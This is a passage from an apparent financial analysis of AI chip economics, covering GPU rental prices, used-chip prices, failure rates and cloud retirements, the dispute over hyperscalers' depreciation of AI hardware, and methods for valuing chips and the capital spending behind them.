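Short-term rents fluctuated more. Ornn's H100 price rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to 7 September, according to 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026). EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a transaction index of $2.74 and a median advertised price of $3.53 in mid-October. Advertised prices that month ranged from $1.49 to $6.98, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, since updated).

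The latest short-term rental price for the H100 is $2.95 an hour on 28 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). On the same date, the price was $6.88 for the H200, $9.52 for the B200 and $10.85 for the B300, a later Blackwell chip. The H100 rented for 31% of the B200's price but does about 24% of its work, based on Temple 8's speeds, so tokens still cost less to produce on the B200.

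Reports from late November disagree about the state of the market. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus. *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, also in The Information, cites brokers who said some AI start-ups were quietly trying to find others to take over servers they had committed to rent. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that Anthropic had handed back chips and that SpaceX, which rents out chips from its own data centres, had cut its Blackwell price from $15.50 an hour to about $11.

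The companies that compile rent indexes saw no such fall. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article, quotes Ornn's head of markets, who had seen only a small, one-off dip in on-demand rents when new US limits on Chinese customers took effect. Over three months, the B200's rent had risen from $6.38 to $8.92 on Ornn's index and from $5.52 to $6.62 on SemiAnalysis's. The head of another provider estimated that the US limits might return about a gigawatt of computing to the market, too little to cause an extraordinary glut.

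Both accounts could be accurate. Brokers hear about large private deals early, but an index may not pick them up until the chips reach the open market. Start-ups subletting their capacity also helped to bring down H100 rents in 2024. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) gives another reason for doubt. The price of AI tokens fell in 2026 while chip rents rose, and growth in customers' spending slowed sharply even though they used more tokens. Rents can rise faster than customers' spending only while AI companies or their investors cover the difference.

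### Used prices of the V100 and A100

Cao and colleagues recorded what old accelerators sold for. They bought V100s in bulk in 2024, assembled 128 of them into a cluster they named DumpsterCluster, and ran it for a year. They also collected eBay prices for the V100 and A100. The yearly rate in the table is the constant percentage loss that would take a chip from its new price to its used price. For the V100, that is 1 − (60 ÷ 10,000)^(1 ÷ 7.8), or 48%.

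| Chip | Price new | Used price, March 2026 | Total loss | Years since release | Loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100, 16 GB | $10,000 | $60 | 99.4% | 7.8 | 48% |
| A100, 40 GB | $12,000 | $1,900 | 84.2% | 5.8 | 27% |
| H100 | about $32,000 | $18,500 | 42% | 3.5 | 14% |

The V100 lost value about as fast as a personal computer in the 1990s, and the A100 about as fast as a desktop after 2003. Cao and colleagues date the V100 from May 2018, but Nvidia announced it a year earlier. Counting from the announcement lowers its yearly loss to 44%. The H100's yearly loss is the roughest estimate of the three, because its new price dates from 2024 and its used price dates from the middle of a shortage.

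Memory also affects a chip's value. Elsewhere in the same paper, Cao and colleagues list a used A100 at $5,800, three times the price of the 40 GB card. They do not name the version, but it is probably the 80 GB one. A model too large for one chip's memory has to be split across several, so the card with less memory becomes obsolete sooner.

They conclude that accelerators lose value faster as they age, and fit a curve to the prices. The evidence for this is thin. They have no used prices from a chip's first three or four years, and their V100 curve implies a price of about $700 in May 2024, when they paid $215. Their last V100 price, $60 in March 2026, was for cards bought in bulk, which may have cost less than single cards on eBay, so the curve probably exaggerates the late drop. The V100 lost 47% of its value a year between its launch at $10,000 and May 2024, and only slightly more, 50%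 a year, from then until March 2026. Their A100 curve implies a price of about $280 by March 2027, which is two weeks' rent at current rates.

A working machine can also lose less of its value than the chips inside it. The cluster originally cost $32,000, of which the 128 V100s made up about $25,600. By March 2026 the chips cost $7,680, but the whole cluster still cost $22,000. The price of the servers, memory and network parts must therefore have risen from about $6,400 to about $14,300, presumably because of the memory shortage.

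The V100's low price makes sense once electricity is included, because running LLaMA-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, costs more on free V100s than on newly bought B200s. At $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, power for the 128 V100s costs about $3.07 an hour. They produce about 1,500 tokens a second, so electricity alone comes to $0.56 per million tokens. A new system with eight B200s costs $600,000 and produces about 36,000 tokens a second. If it runs constantly for six years, its purchase price and the chips' electricity together come to about $0.09 per million tokens.

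With a model of 8 billion parameters, the order reverses. Electricity for the V100s costs about $0.004 per million tokens, compared with $0.007 for a B200's purchase price and electricity. These figures leave out space and staff, which would add more to the cost of the V100s because the older chips take up so much room. Cao and colleagues likewise find that old chips are economical only where electricity is cheap.

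### How long an A100 can cover its running cost

Zeoli reports that an A100 rented for between $1.02 and $1.58 an hour in September 2026, and estimates that it cost about $0.40 an hour to run, nearly all of it for data-centre space. Whelan's rule is that an owner should switch a machine off when it no longer earns more than it costs to run. If the rent starts at $1.25 and falls by 18% a year, it would reach $0.40 after 5.7 years (1.25 × 0.82^5.7 ≈ 0.40), when the A100 would be 12 years old.

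The 18% is Zeoli's estimate of how fast A100 rents have fallen since 2020. It is uncertain because it compares Amazon's list price of $4.10 at launch with market prices in 2026. The table therefore also includes faster declines and a running cost twice as high. The value is the sum of all future surpluses, ignoring interest, for a chip that is always rented.

| Yearly fall in rent | Running cost, $ an hour | Years left | Age at retirement | Value today | Fall in value over the next year |
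|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 0.40 | 5.7 | 12 | $17,400 | 37% |
| 27% | 0.40 | 3.6 | 10 | $11,000 | 54% |
| 40% | 0.40 | 2.2 | 8.6 | $6,800 | 75% |
| 18% | 0.80 | 2.2 | 8.6 | $4,100 | 71% |

The last column shows one reason why resale prices can fall faster than rents. A rent covers only the next hour or year of use, while a resale price covers all the surplus a machine has left. As in Whelan's model, that surplus falls faster than the machine's earnings. In a shortage, resale prices can even fall while rents rise, if buyers expect high rents to end soon.

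Every value in the table is well above the $1,900 that a used 40 GB A100 cost in March. At a surplus of $0.85 an hour, the card would earn back its price in about three months. But a buyer can't rent out a bare card without a server, a network, a place in a data centre and customers, and several of those were scarce in 2026. Whoever owns the scarce part can keep most of the profit. The rents may also apply mainly to the 80 GB version, and few old chips are in use every hour of the year. A company that already has its A100s installed should therefore not use the eBay price to estimate what they will earn, and a lender that would have to remove and sell them should not value them by their rent.

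### How often the chips fail

An A100 can earn rent until 2032 only if it keeps working. A common estimate that about 9% of accelerators fail each year comes from Meta's account of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. According to Zeoli, training stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, including 148 times because of faulty GPUs and 72 times because of their memory. Those 220 stoppages amount to about 9 a year for every 100 chips.

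But Meta counted interruptions to a training job, not chips that failed permanently. Thousands of chips work in sync during training, so a fault in one can stop them all. Most memory faults need only a restart, after which the chip avoids the damaged part of its memory. The same chip can also cause more than one interruption.

Replacement records give much lower rates. Zeoli cites Delta, a research cluster at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, whose records cover 448 A100s over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days. Its operators replaced six cards in all. The yearly rates he gives, 0.36% for the A100 and 0.82% for the H100, correspond to four A100s and two H100s.

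| Yearly failure rate | Share of chips still working after six years |
|---|---|
| 0.36% (A100s on Delta) | 98% |
| 0.82% (H100s on Delta) | 95% |
| 9% (Meta's stoppages, misread as dead chips) | 57% |

The H100s had only two failures in less than five months, so their true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 3%. Delta's A100 record covers about two and a half years, so it cannot rule out a later rise in failures. Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran 27,756 V100s at more than 80% utilisation for five and a half years, and only 0.4% of them ever had a double-bit error, a memory fault that the chip can detect but not correct. That figure leaves out other kinds of failure, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that heavy use makes a chip fail within one to three years. Zeoli traces that claim to a single post quoting an unnamed Alphabet engineer.

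Second-hand chips may be less reliable than these. Cao and colleagues stress-tested theirs, rejected the unsuitable ones and kept 10% more than they needed.

### When the clouds retired old chips

Cloud companies have withdrawn several generations of accelerators that still worked. Ornn's *On GPU Depreciation* quotes Microsoft Azure's withdrawal dates, and Zeoli also reports the withdrawal of Google's last P100s.

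| Chip | Released | Withdrawn | Age of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| K80 | 2014 | Azure, August or September 2023 | about 9 years |
| P100 | 2016 | Azure, August or September 2023 | about 7 years |
| P100 | 2016 | Google, September 2026 | about 10 years |
| V100 | 2017 | Azure, September 2025 | about 8 years |

Zeoli gives slightly lower ages, about seven years for the K80 and nine for Google's P100s, perhaps because he counts from when the clouds first offered them. These are the ages of chip models, and an individual chip can be much younger than its model. A V100 that a cloud company installed in 2021 would have served only four years by September 2025. The leasing companies of the 1960s overlooked this difference when they assumed a ten-year life for every IBM 360, starting from the day they bought it.

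Nvidia also influences when a chip becomes obsolete. In August 2025 it released a version of CUDA, the software most AI programs use to run on Nvidia chips, without support for the V100's generation. Owners can stay on an older version, but new programs will increasingly need the newer one. Bulk prices for the V100 fell from $170 in July 2024 to $60 or less in March 2026. The CUDA release could have contributed by reducing demand, and Azure's retirement of the chip during the same period could have contributed by adding to supply.

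If the A100 follows the same pattern, clouds will withdraw it between 2027 and 2030, when the model is seven to ten years old. That is earlier than the 2032 date from the 18% decline, and closer to the other rows of the table. Zeoli reports that CoreWeave signed an A100 contract in August 2026 that runs to 2029, so at least one customer expects to need the chip for most of that period.

A shortage of power could lead owners to retire old chips sooner, because new chips could use the power instead. A B200 draws as much power as two and a half A100s. If A100 rents fall by 18% a year from $1.25 an hour, two and a half A100s would earn an average surplus over running costs of about $0.98 an hour over the next five years. Cao and colleagues put the full cost of a B200, including its share of the system, at $75,000, or $1.71 an hour over five years, and running it might cost another $1.00 an hour.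 The B200 would therefore have to rent for an average of more than about $3.70 an hour, before interest, to earn more than the A100s.

The B200's short-term rent of $9.52 in late November was far above that. But five-year B200 contracts would bring in about $2.40 to $4.50 if they pay between a quarter and just under half of the short-term price, as in Cape Fear Advisors' comparison. An owner short of power should replace the A100s now if the rent is at the top of that range, and keep them if it is at the bottom.

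## The dispute over AI chip depreciation

Critics and defenders of the cloud companies' accounting draw opposite conclusions from much of the same evidence on rents and chip lifespans. The dispute reached a wide audience in November 2025, when the investor Michael Burry, known for predicting the US housing collapse of 2008, accused the largest cloud companies of depreciating AI hardware too slowly. He called this "one of the more common frauds of the modern era" and estimated it would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

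The companies depreciate servers full of Nvidia chips over five or six years, but Burry thinks Nvidia replaces its chips so quickly that their economic life is only two or three years (Usvyatsky, *Depreciation of GPUs*, 2025).

### The assumptions behind the $176 billion

Burry's total depends on how long the companies depreciate the hardware, how long it actually lasts and how much of it they buy. National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025) describes the change he has in mind as replacing schedules of four to six years with ones closer to two or three.

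The table applies several combinations to companies that together buy $100 billion of hardware a year from 2026 to 2028, spread evenly over each year. It assumes straight-line depreciation and excludes earlier purchases.

| Life in the accounts | Real life | Understated depreciation, 2026 to 2028 | Yearly purchases that would produce $176 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 2 years | $125 billion | $141 billion |
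| 6 years | 3 years | $75 billion | $235 billion |
| 5 years | 3 years | $60 billion | $293 billion |
| 6 years | 5 years | $15 billion | $1,173 billion |

In the second row, the yearly charge on $100 billion of hardware should be $33.3 billion but is $16.7 billion. By the end of 2028, the hardware bought in 2026 will have been in use for an average of 2.5 years, the 2027 purchases for 1.5 years and the 2028 purchases for half a year. These add up to 4.5 years, which at $16.7 billion a year comes to $75 billion.

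Total depreciation also depends on older hardware. A server bought in 2022 would be fully depreciated before 2026 on a three-year schedule, but on a six-year schedule it still adds to the company's expenses that year. If the companies had bought the same amount every year since 2020, the two schedules would give the same total depreciation for 2026 to 2028. Burry's figure therefore depends as much on growth in purchases as on how long a chip lasts.

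Zeoli puts the four largest buyers' planned capital spending for 2026 at about $670 billion, up from roughly $380 billion in 2025. If 60% of that goes to computing hardware and spending then stays level, they will buy about $400 billion of hardware a year. A six-year depreciation schedule would understate depreciation by about $300 billion if the hardware lasts three years, far more than Burry estimated, and by $60 billion if it lasts five.

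Burry also estimated that slow depreciation would inflate profits by 26.9% at Oracle and 20.8% at Meta. The Deep Dive's *Michael Burry Flags Big Tech’s Depreciation Tweaks Could Overstate Earnings* gives these figures for 2028. By those estimates, correcting the accounts would cut reported profit by about 21% at Oracle (26.9 ÷ 126.9) and 17% at Meta.

*The Economist* calculated in September 2025 that a three-year life would lower the combined yearly pre-tax profit of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle by $26 billion, or about 8%, according to *The ‘Big Short’ investor betting $1 billion against the AI bubble* (Roytburg, 2025). Burry's total works out at $59 billion a year. Much of the difference is probably because he was looking at later years, when the companies will own much more hardware.

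### Product cycles and economic lives

A month before Burry's post, Kshirsagar argued in *Lifespan of AI Chips* that AI chips last only one to three years. He is a former antitrust litigator who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton University. Kshirsagar cited an unnamed Google architect who thought heavy use would destroy a chip within three years. He also pointed out that Nvidia's GB200 runs trained models four to five times as fast as an H100, so owners of older chips cannot compete with owners of new ones.

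The claim about wear is the weaker of the two. Replacement records show far fewer failures than claimed, and Zeoli adds that Alphabet's head of infrastructure said in October 2025 that the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were fully utilised. Nvidia's finance chief has said the same of the A100. Both executives had an interest in saying that chips last, but they also had much better data than an anonymous poster.

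Obsolescence is harder to dismiss. In Geske and colleagues' data, a personal computer lost little value to obsolescence until it was two processor generations behind, then lost value quickly. Nvidia used to release a new generation every 18 to 24 months and now does so every year, so its chips fall three generations behind in three years instead of about five. A short product cycle does not by itself shorten a chip's life, but if accelerators behave like PCs and each generation still improves as much as before, Burry is right that past chip lifespans are too optimistic a guide to future ones.

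Kshirsagar was most concerned about competition. In his example, Microsoft spends $40 billion of its $80 billion AI budget for the year on computing hardware. If the hardware actually lasts three years, it costs about $13 billion a year, but Microsoft reports only about $6.5 billion a year by depreciating it over six. Kshirsagar thinks this lower reported expense lets Microsoft subsidise its partner OpenAI, which can then charge customers less while they are choosing a supplier and becoming too dependent to switch.

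His example covers only one year's purchases. If Microsoft started from nothing and spent $40 billion every year, the gap would grow to $20 billion in the third year, then shrink to zero by the sixth. That roughly matches his warning that the accounts would overstate profits for three to six years.

The choice of depreciation schedule changes Microsoft's reported profit, but not the price it pays for its chips. Assuming a longer useful life can help it undercut rivals only if its managers misjudge their costs, or if investors respond to the higher reported profits by supplying money more cheaply. Kshirsagar relies partly on the effect on investors, but doesn't estimate how much cheaper their money becomes.

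### Whether a long estimate is misleading

Cooper and Usvyatsky both deny that a long useful life amounts to fraud, because a useful life is the company's own estimate. Usvyatsky explains that critics would have to show that the estimate was unreasonable given what the company knew at the time, or that the company broke the accounting rules, not just that the estimate turned out to be wrong.

She also gives reasons why the right answer could differ between companies. A firm that trains models continuously may wear its chips out faster than one that only runs finished models, and liquid cooling may make chips last longer.

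Usvyatsky still expects companies that depreciate servers over six years to shorten that period for GPUs. When Amazon and Alphabet lengthened their servers' assumed lives between 2022 and 2024, many of their data centres contained mostly ordinary processors. She thinks the companies probably set a life for servers in general and did not revisit it as GPUs took up more of the fleet, without ever deciding that a GPU would last six years. This is a better criticism than Burry's charge of fraud, because it does not assume that the companies meant to deceive anyone, and it explains how a reasonable estimate could have become a poor one.

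Cooper also replies that a company that assumes too long a useful life eventually has to raise its yearly depreciation charges or take a loss when it retires equipment early, as Amazon did with its charge of about $920 million. Managers dislike explaining such losses, so they have a reason to choose realistic estimates.

The correction can come too late to help investors. If a company spends $30 billion on chips and depreciates them over six years, it charges $5 billion a year. If it retires them after three years, it must charge the remaining $15 billion at once. The total charge is right, but reported profit was $5 billion a year too high for those three years, and anyone who bought shares during that time relied on the higher figure. Cooper acknowledges that companies may leave such losses out of the adjusted profits they present to investors, which weakens the incentive he describes.

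### Whether old chips earn enough

Nvidia answered Burry in a memo to Wall Street analysts. Its main point on depreciation, according to a CNBC report cited by National Law Review, was that customers depreciate the chips over four to six years based on how long they have seen them last and how heavily they use them. Nvidia benefits if customers believe its chips last, and the customers' accounting choices don't prove that those lifespans are right. The companies could settle the question by publishing the observations behind their choices.

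A spokesperson for Nvidia also pointed to the secondary market, where buyers use older chips for less demanding work. MBI Deep Dives' *The Depreciation Battleground* gives the hypothetical example of YouTube converting new videos every night into lists of numbers that describe each video's content, for use in search and recommendations. Nobody is waiting for the results, so old A100s could do the job, and they would still be faster and cheaper than ordinary processors.

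Kshirsagar replied in December 2025 with Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*. He accepted that a healthy secondary market might justify a life of five or six years, but argued that it would have to meet three conditions:

- Enough buyers must want old chips. Nvidia's data-centre business was selling more than $115 billion of products a year, and he thought the market for used ones was a fraction of that size, because most companies rent computing power instead of running their own.
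- New chips must not arrive faster than buyers can absorb the old ones. He compared this to Tesla's price cuts on new cars, after which its used cars lost 25% to 30% of their value a year.
- Rents must show strong demand for old chips. In mid-December an H100 rented for $2.10 an hour and an A100 for $1.35, which he described as little more than running costs.

If Zeoli's estimate of $0.40 an hour is roughly right, Kshirsagar was wrong about running costs, because an A100 rented for $1.35 an hour, more than three times as much. The A100 had only 32% of an H100's peak speed but rented for 64% of the H100's price, which suggests that customers valued old chips highly.

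He also predicted that once Nvidia's Blackwell chips became common, running H100s where power is scarce would make no sense at any rent. H100 rents rose in 2026, which is evidence against his prediction so far. The first two conditions remain largely untested because new chips were scarce for most of 2026 and few owners needed to sell their old ones.

Critics question whether the rise in rents reflects lasting demand. In *The Heretic’s Guide to AI’s Stars Part III*, Burry (2026) argues that a temporary phase of training and benchmarking is distorting demand for Nvidia's products. Richard Jarc, an analyst quoted by Roytburg, had already said that H100s stayed busy largely because a few companies were using investors' money to subsidise what customers paid for computing. Both arguments are compatible with old chips earning money now, but if either is right, rents in a shortage are a poor guide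 to what a chip will earn in its fifth and sixth years.

Both sides also cite remarks by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. In a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, he said he "didn't want to get stuck with massive scale of one generation", because later chips would need different power and cooling. Burry took this as a sign that the six-year life is a fiction. MBI Deep Dives, whose author says he is on the other side of Burry's bet, replies that Nadella was only explaining why Microsoft spreads its purchases over several generations.

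That reading fits the words better. Nadella's remark is also more relevant to buildings than to chips. Microsoft has since raised the useful life of its data centres from 15 years to 25, although he expects later generations of chips to need very different data centres. A building that cannot power or cool the newest chips might still suit old ones, which would give Microsoft a reason to keep the old chips.

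Nadella made his November 2026 argument about software and old hardware at the DealBook Summit, a *New York Times* conference. *Satya Nadella at DealBook* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also said Microsoft could stay just behind the most advanced models with far less computing power. If other companies can do the same, they will have less need for the newest chips, but they will also need fewer chips overall, which would lower rents for old ones.

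### Income that arrives early

Even if six years is the right useful life, straight-line depreciation may record too little expense in the early years. Zeoli argues this using the example of an H100 that cost $40,000 in late 2023. He assumes the owner rents it out 70% of the time, or 6,132 hours a year, charging short-term prices for the first three years and then the March 2026 contract rent of $2.35 an hour.

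The table compares Zeoli's result with that of a chip rented on one-year contracts, at SemiAnalysis's midpoint rents for the first three years and $2.35 an hour after that. From the fourth year, both chips rent for $2.35 an hour, but the contract chip earns more because its customer pays for all 8,760 hours of the year. Both cash columns are after running costs of $0.40 an hour, which leaves $1.95 an hour in the fourth year. The contract chip earns 8,760 × $1.95 that year, or about $17,100, and Zeoli's earns 6,132 × $1.95, or about $12,000.

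| Year | Cash at short-term rents, $ | Cash on one-year contracts, $ | Straight-line charge, $ | Sum-of-years'-digits charge, $ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,500 | 22,600 | 6,667 | 11,429 |
| 2 | 17,800 | 16,600 | 6,667 | 9,524 |
| 3 | 14,700 | 11,800 | 6,667 | 7,619 |
| 4 | 12,000 | 17,100 | 6,667 | 5,714 |
| 5 | 12,000 | 17,100 | 6,667 | 3,810 |
| 6 | 12,000 | 17,100 | 6,667 | 1,905 |

A chip rented out at short-term rates brings in half of its six years' cash in the first two years. Straight-line depreciation charges the same amount every year, so it rises from 21% of the cash in the first year to 56% in the sixth, and reported profit on the chip falls from about $25,800 to $5,300. Zeoli prefers the sum-of-years'-digits method, which charges more in the early years, but says nobody in the industry uses it. MBI Deep Dives suggests that finance chiefs don't volunteer to switch because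 it would cut profits just when investors are watching AI spending most closely.

Zeoli's example overstates the problem, because few customers paid the panic prices of 2023 for a whole year. On one-year contracts, a chip earns only 38% of its cash in the first two years, not far above the 33% of its cost that straight-line depreciation charges over the same period. But that share depends on the rents of the 2026 shortage lasting until 2029. If the rent instead falls by 18% a year after the fourth year, to $1.93 and then $1.58, the chip earns about $13,400 in the fifth year and $10,300 in the sixth, and the share earned in the first two years rises to about 43%.

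The steady fall in older computers' earnings, as in Whelan's model, is a stronger reason for charging more depreciation in the early years. H100 rents followed that pattern until late 2025, and they would probably do so again if supply returned to normal.

### How growth lowers the charge

If chips do earn most of their money early, a fast-growing company looks more profitable than a stable one with the same chips and the same accounting. More of its chips are in their high-earning years, but under straight-line depreciation the annual expense for a new chip is the same as for an old one. Zeoli calculates that when a company's chip purchases grow by 50% a year, 61% of its chips are in their first two years of use, compared with 33% when purchases are constant.

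Suppose a company's chip purchases grow by 50% a year for many years until they reach 100,000 a year, at $40,000 per chip, and then stay at that level. Each chip earns the cash shown in Zeoli's column and leaves service after six years.

| | Cash after running costs | Straight-line depreciation | Straight-line, share of cash | Sum-of-years'-digits, share of cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year of growth | $5.8 billion | $1.8 billion | 31% | 41% |
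| 1 year later | $7.1 billion | $2.4 billion | 34% | 42% |
| 2 years later | $8.2 billion | $2.9 billion | 36% | 42% |
| 3 years later | $9.0 billion | $3.4 billion | 38% | 42% |
| 4 years later | $9.7 billion | $3.8 billion | 39% | 41% |
| 5 years later | $10.1 billion | $4.0 billion | 40% | 40% |

The share of cash left as profit falls from 69% to 60% after growth stops, although no chip has failed, rents are as expected and the company has not changed its accounting. Profit in dollars still rises, from $4.0 billion to $6.1 billion, because the fleet keeps growing until it contains six equal years of purchases. An investor who expected the 69% margin to last would still be disappointed. If growth were 75% a year, depreciation would start at 29% of cash. Under the sum-of-years'-digits method, the profit share barely changes.

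The effect requires both fast growth and chips that earn more in their early years. If a chip earned the same amount every year, straight-line depreciation would equal the same share of cash at any growth rate. With the one-year contract figures from the earlier table, depreciation would equal nearly the same share of cash during growth (37%) as after it (39%).

Fast growth also lowers the depreciation charge because companies do not depreciate equipment until it is ready for use. National Law Review puts the hyperscalers' unfinished assets, including data centres, at more than $100 billion. Jim Morrow, an investor who agrees with Burry, told Roytburg that $35 billion of GPUs without power would lose a billion dollars in value a month. A three-year life implies that rate ($35 billion ÷ 36), but none of the loss would appear in the owner's accounts yet. Morrow said he had no long positions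 in technology shares, so he would not lose money if others came to agree with him.

### Rajgopal and Meta's chips

Rajgopal thinks the dispute mixes up three questions: whether companies spread the cost of chips over too many years, whether they spend enough to keep up, and whether the investment earns more than it costs to fund. A company can depreciate its chips sensibly and still lose money for its investors. A $40,000 chip that brings in $8,000 a year for six years, after running costs, shows a small profit every year under straight-line depreciation. But the return is only about 5.5% a year, which is poor if investors could get 10% elsewhere.

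Two estimates of chip life in Fortune (2026) differ partly because they measure different things. Brightman, a critic of AI spending, counts hardware as obsolete when its revenue no longer covers its purchase cost, running cost and cost of capital, and says this happens after about three years. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, gives a useful life of five to six years. Brightman is testing whether buying the chip is profitable, but an owner deciding whether to keep running it can ignore the purchase price. A chip could therefore fail Brightman's test after three years and still be worth running for six.

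To judge whether companies spend enough to keep up, Rajgopal borrows a measure from the investor Warren Buffett, who wrote in 1986 that owners should subtract from profit whatever a business must spend to keep its competitive position and sales volume. Investors often use depreciation to estimate this maintenance spending, but that works only when technology and prices are stable.

Depreciation on a company's AI chips can differ greatly from what the company later needs to spend to stay competitive. A company that bought 100,000 chips for $4 billion will charge $4 billion of depreciation over their lives. If the price of computing power falls by 18% a year, it could buy the same power for about $1.2 billion six years later. But if its rivals expanded their computing power by 50% a year over that period, it would need more than eleven times its original computing power to keep its relative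 position, which would cost about $14 billion.

Rajgopal reconstructed an estimate of Meta's fleet of AI chips from public data to find out how much an outsider can learn, and published his assumptions in a spreadsheet. He chose Meta because it has said more than its rivals about how many chips it has, and because it does not rent computing power to customers, which makes its figures easier to interpret. He wants investors to have enough information to test each of the three questions separately.

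The age of Meta's chips is evidence of how long Meta keeps them, but not of how much they earn. Meta uses some of them to choose which adverts people see, but its advertising income also depends on its software, data and engineers. Resale prices are only a rough check on what the chips are worth to Meta, because Meta does not sell them and a buyer would not use them to run Meta's advertising system. Only Meta's managers can estimate an old chip's value to the company, and Rajgopal warns that such forecasts tend to be optimistic.

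## Valuing AI chips and the debt secured on them

Lenders and investors have to value AI chips from outside evidence. One method is to apply the rates at which earlier computers lost value. Another is to add up the rent a chip could still earn.

### An accelerator after three years

In the table's example, a company pays $40,000 for an accelerator and its share of a server, and depreciates it over six years by the straight-line method. The table compares the book value with the market value at three constant annual rates of loss. The first, 18%, is the rate at which the price of a given peak speed fell between the V100 and the B200. The second, 29%, is the gap Oliner found between one IBM mainframe model and another a year older. The third, 50%, is close to the annual loss for both personal computers in the 1990s and the V100.

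| Age in years | Book value, $ | Falls 18% a year, $ | Falls 29% a year, $ | Falls 50% a year, $ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33,300 | 32,800 | 28,400 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 26,700 | 26,900 | 20,200 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 20,000 | 22,100 | 14,300 | 5,000 |
| 4 | 13,300 | 18,100 | 10,200 | 2,500 |
| 5 | 6,700 | 14,800 | 7,200 | 1,300 |

The 18% rate is optimistic because it covers only revaluation, not obsolescence. Mainframes, recent desktops and the A100 lost between 25% and 33% of their value a year from all causes, so 29% is a reasonable middle estimate.

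At that rate the chip is worth $5,700 less than its book value after three years, but slightly more after five. A company that keeps the chip for its whole useful life may therefore never have to record an extra loss, but a lender that has to sell it in the third year takes the full loss.

### What the chip can still earn

An owner who plans to keep the chip cares more about its future rent. For each remaining year, the calculation is:

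present value = (hours in the year × share rented × hourly rent − running cost) ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years from now

The discount rate is the yearly return the owner could earn elsewhere on an investment of similar risk. The chip's value is the sum of these amounts.

Suppose the three-year-old chip is an H100 that rents for $2.35 an hour, the midpoint for one-year contracts in March 2026. The rent falls by 18% a year, customers rent the chip 80% of the time, and the owner retires it after three more years. The chip costs $0.40 an hour to run, whether or not a customer is renting it. At a discount rate of 10%, the chip is worth about $25,700. The table changes one assumption at a time.

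| Change | Value, $ | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Rent starts at $1.70, as in October 2025 | 16,200 | −37% |
| Running cost doubles to $0.80 | 17,000 | −34% |
| Customers rent the chip 60% of the time | 17,100 | −33% |
| Rent falls by 40% a year | 18,900 | −27% |
| The owner retires the chip after two years | 20,100 | −22% |
| The discount rate is 20% | 22,100 | −14% |

The chip's value depends most on rental income. A 10% cut in either the starting rent or the hours rented lowers the value by 13%. A 10% rise in running cost lowers it by only 3%, and raising the discount rate from 10% to 11% lowers it by less than 2%. Rent is also very hard to forecast. At the short-term rent of $2.95 in late November 2026, the same chip would be worth $34,500, more than twice its value at the contract rent of thirteen months earlier.

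In a glut, several of these inputs would get worse together. If the rent starts at $1.70 and falls by 40% a year, and customers rent the chip only 60% of the time, the chip is worth about $6,500. That is close to the $5,000 in the first table, so a chip could lose value about as fast as a 1990s PC even if hardware progress didn't speed up.

### What it costs to keep replacing chips

A shorter chip life also makes the business more capital-intensive. A company that replaces a $500 billion fleet every six years has to spend about $83 billion a year. Replacing it every three years raises that to about $167 billion. If the company's revenue is $250 billion a year, replacement would take 33% of revenue with a six-year life and 67% with a three-year life.

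These sums buy more computing power each time. If the price of computing power falls by 18% a year, a company that only wanted to restore its original capacity would pay about $152 billion after six years, or $25 billion a year. If it replaced the chips after three years, it would pay $276 billion, or $92 billion a year. Halving the chips' life would then more than triple the annual cost of replacement, because the company would buy again before prices had fallen as far.

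*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, Bank of Italy, 2026) estimates that new AI data centres can pay for themselves quickly at current prices and utilisation. It still lists short reinvestment cycles and uncertain demand as medium-term risks. Quick payback protects owners of today's chips, but those who reinvest the money face the same uncertainty with the next generation.

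### Capital spending and cash in 2026

The largest buyers spend far more than they need to replace old hardware, because they are still expanding. Fitzgerald (2026) estimates in *Follow the CAPEX* that their combined planned spending for 2026 is $720 billion to $740 billion, above the $670 billion that Zeoli counted. These buyers spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

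The table shows Fitzgerald's figures for planned spending alongside free cash flow, which is the cash a business generates minus its capital spending. The cash-flow figures come from CNR's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026).

| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $195 billion to $205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
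| Microsoft | $170 billion | $18.6 billion |
| Meta | $135 billion to $145 billion | −$2.1 billion |

Over the twelve months to September, the four companies together had free cash flow of about $62 billion, 70% less than a year earlier. Microsoft spent less than planned because suppliers delivered some capacity late, which raised its free cash flow.

Amazon's free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion over the same twelve months, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026), compared with the $11.2 billion Amazon had reported for calendar 2025. Yet Amazon (2026) announced its highest operating margin ever, 13.9%, for the third quarter. Profit can rise while free cash flow falls because profit subtracts only the period's depreciation, while free cash flow subtracts everything the company paid for equipment in the period. The useful life a company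 chooses therefore doesn't affect its free cash flow.

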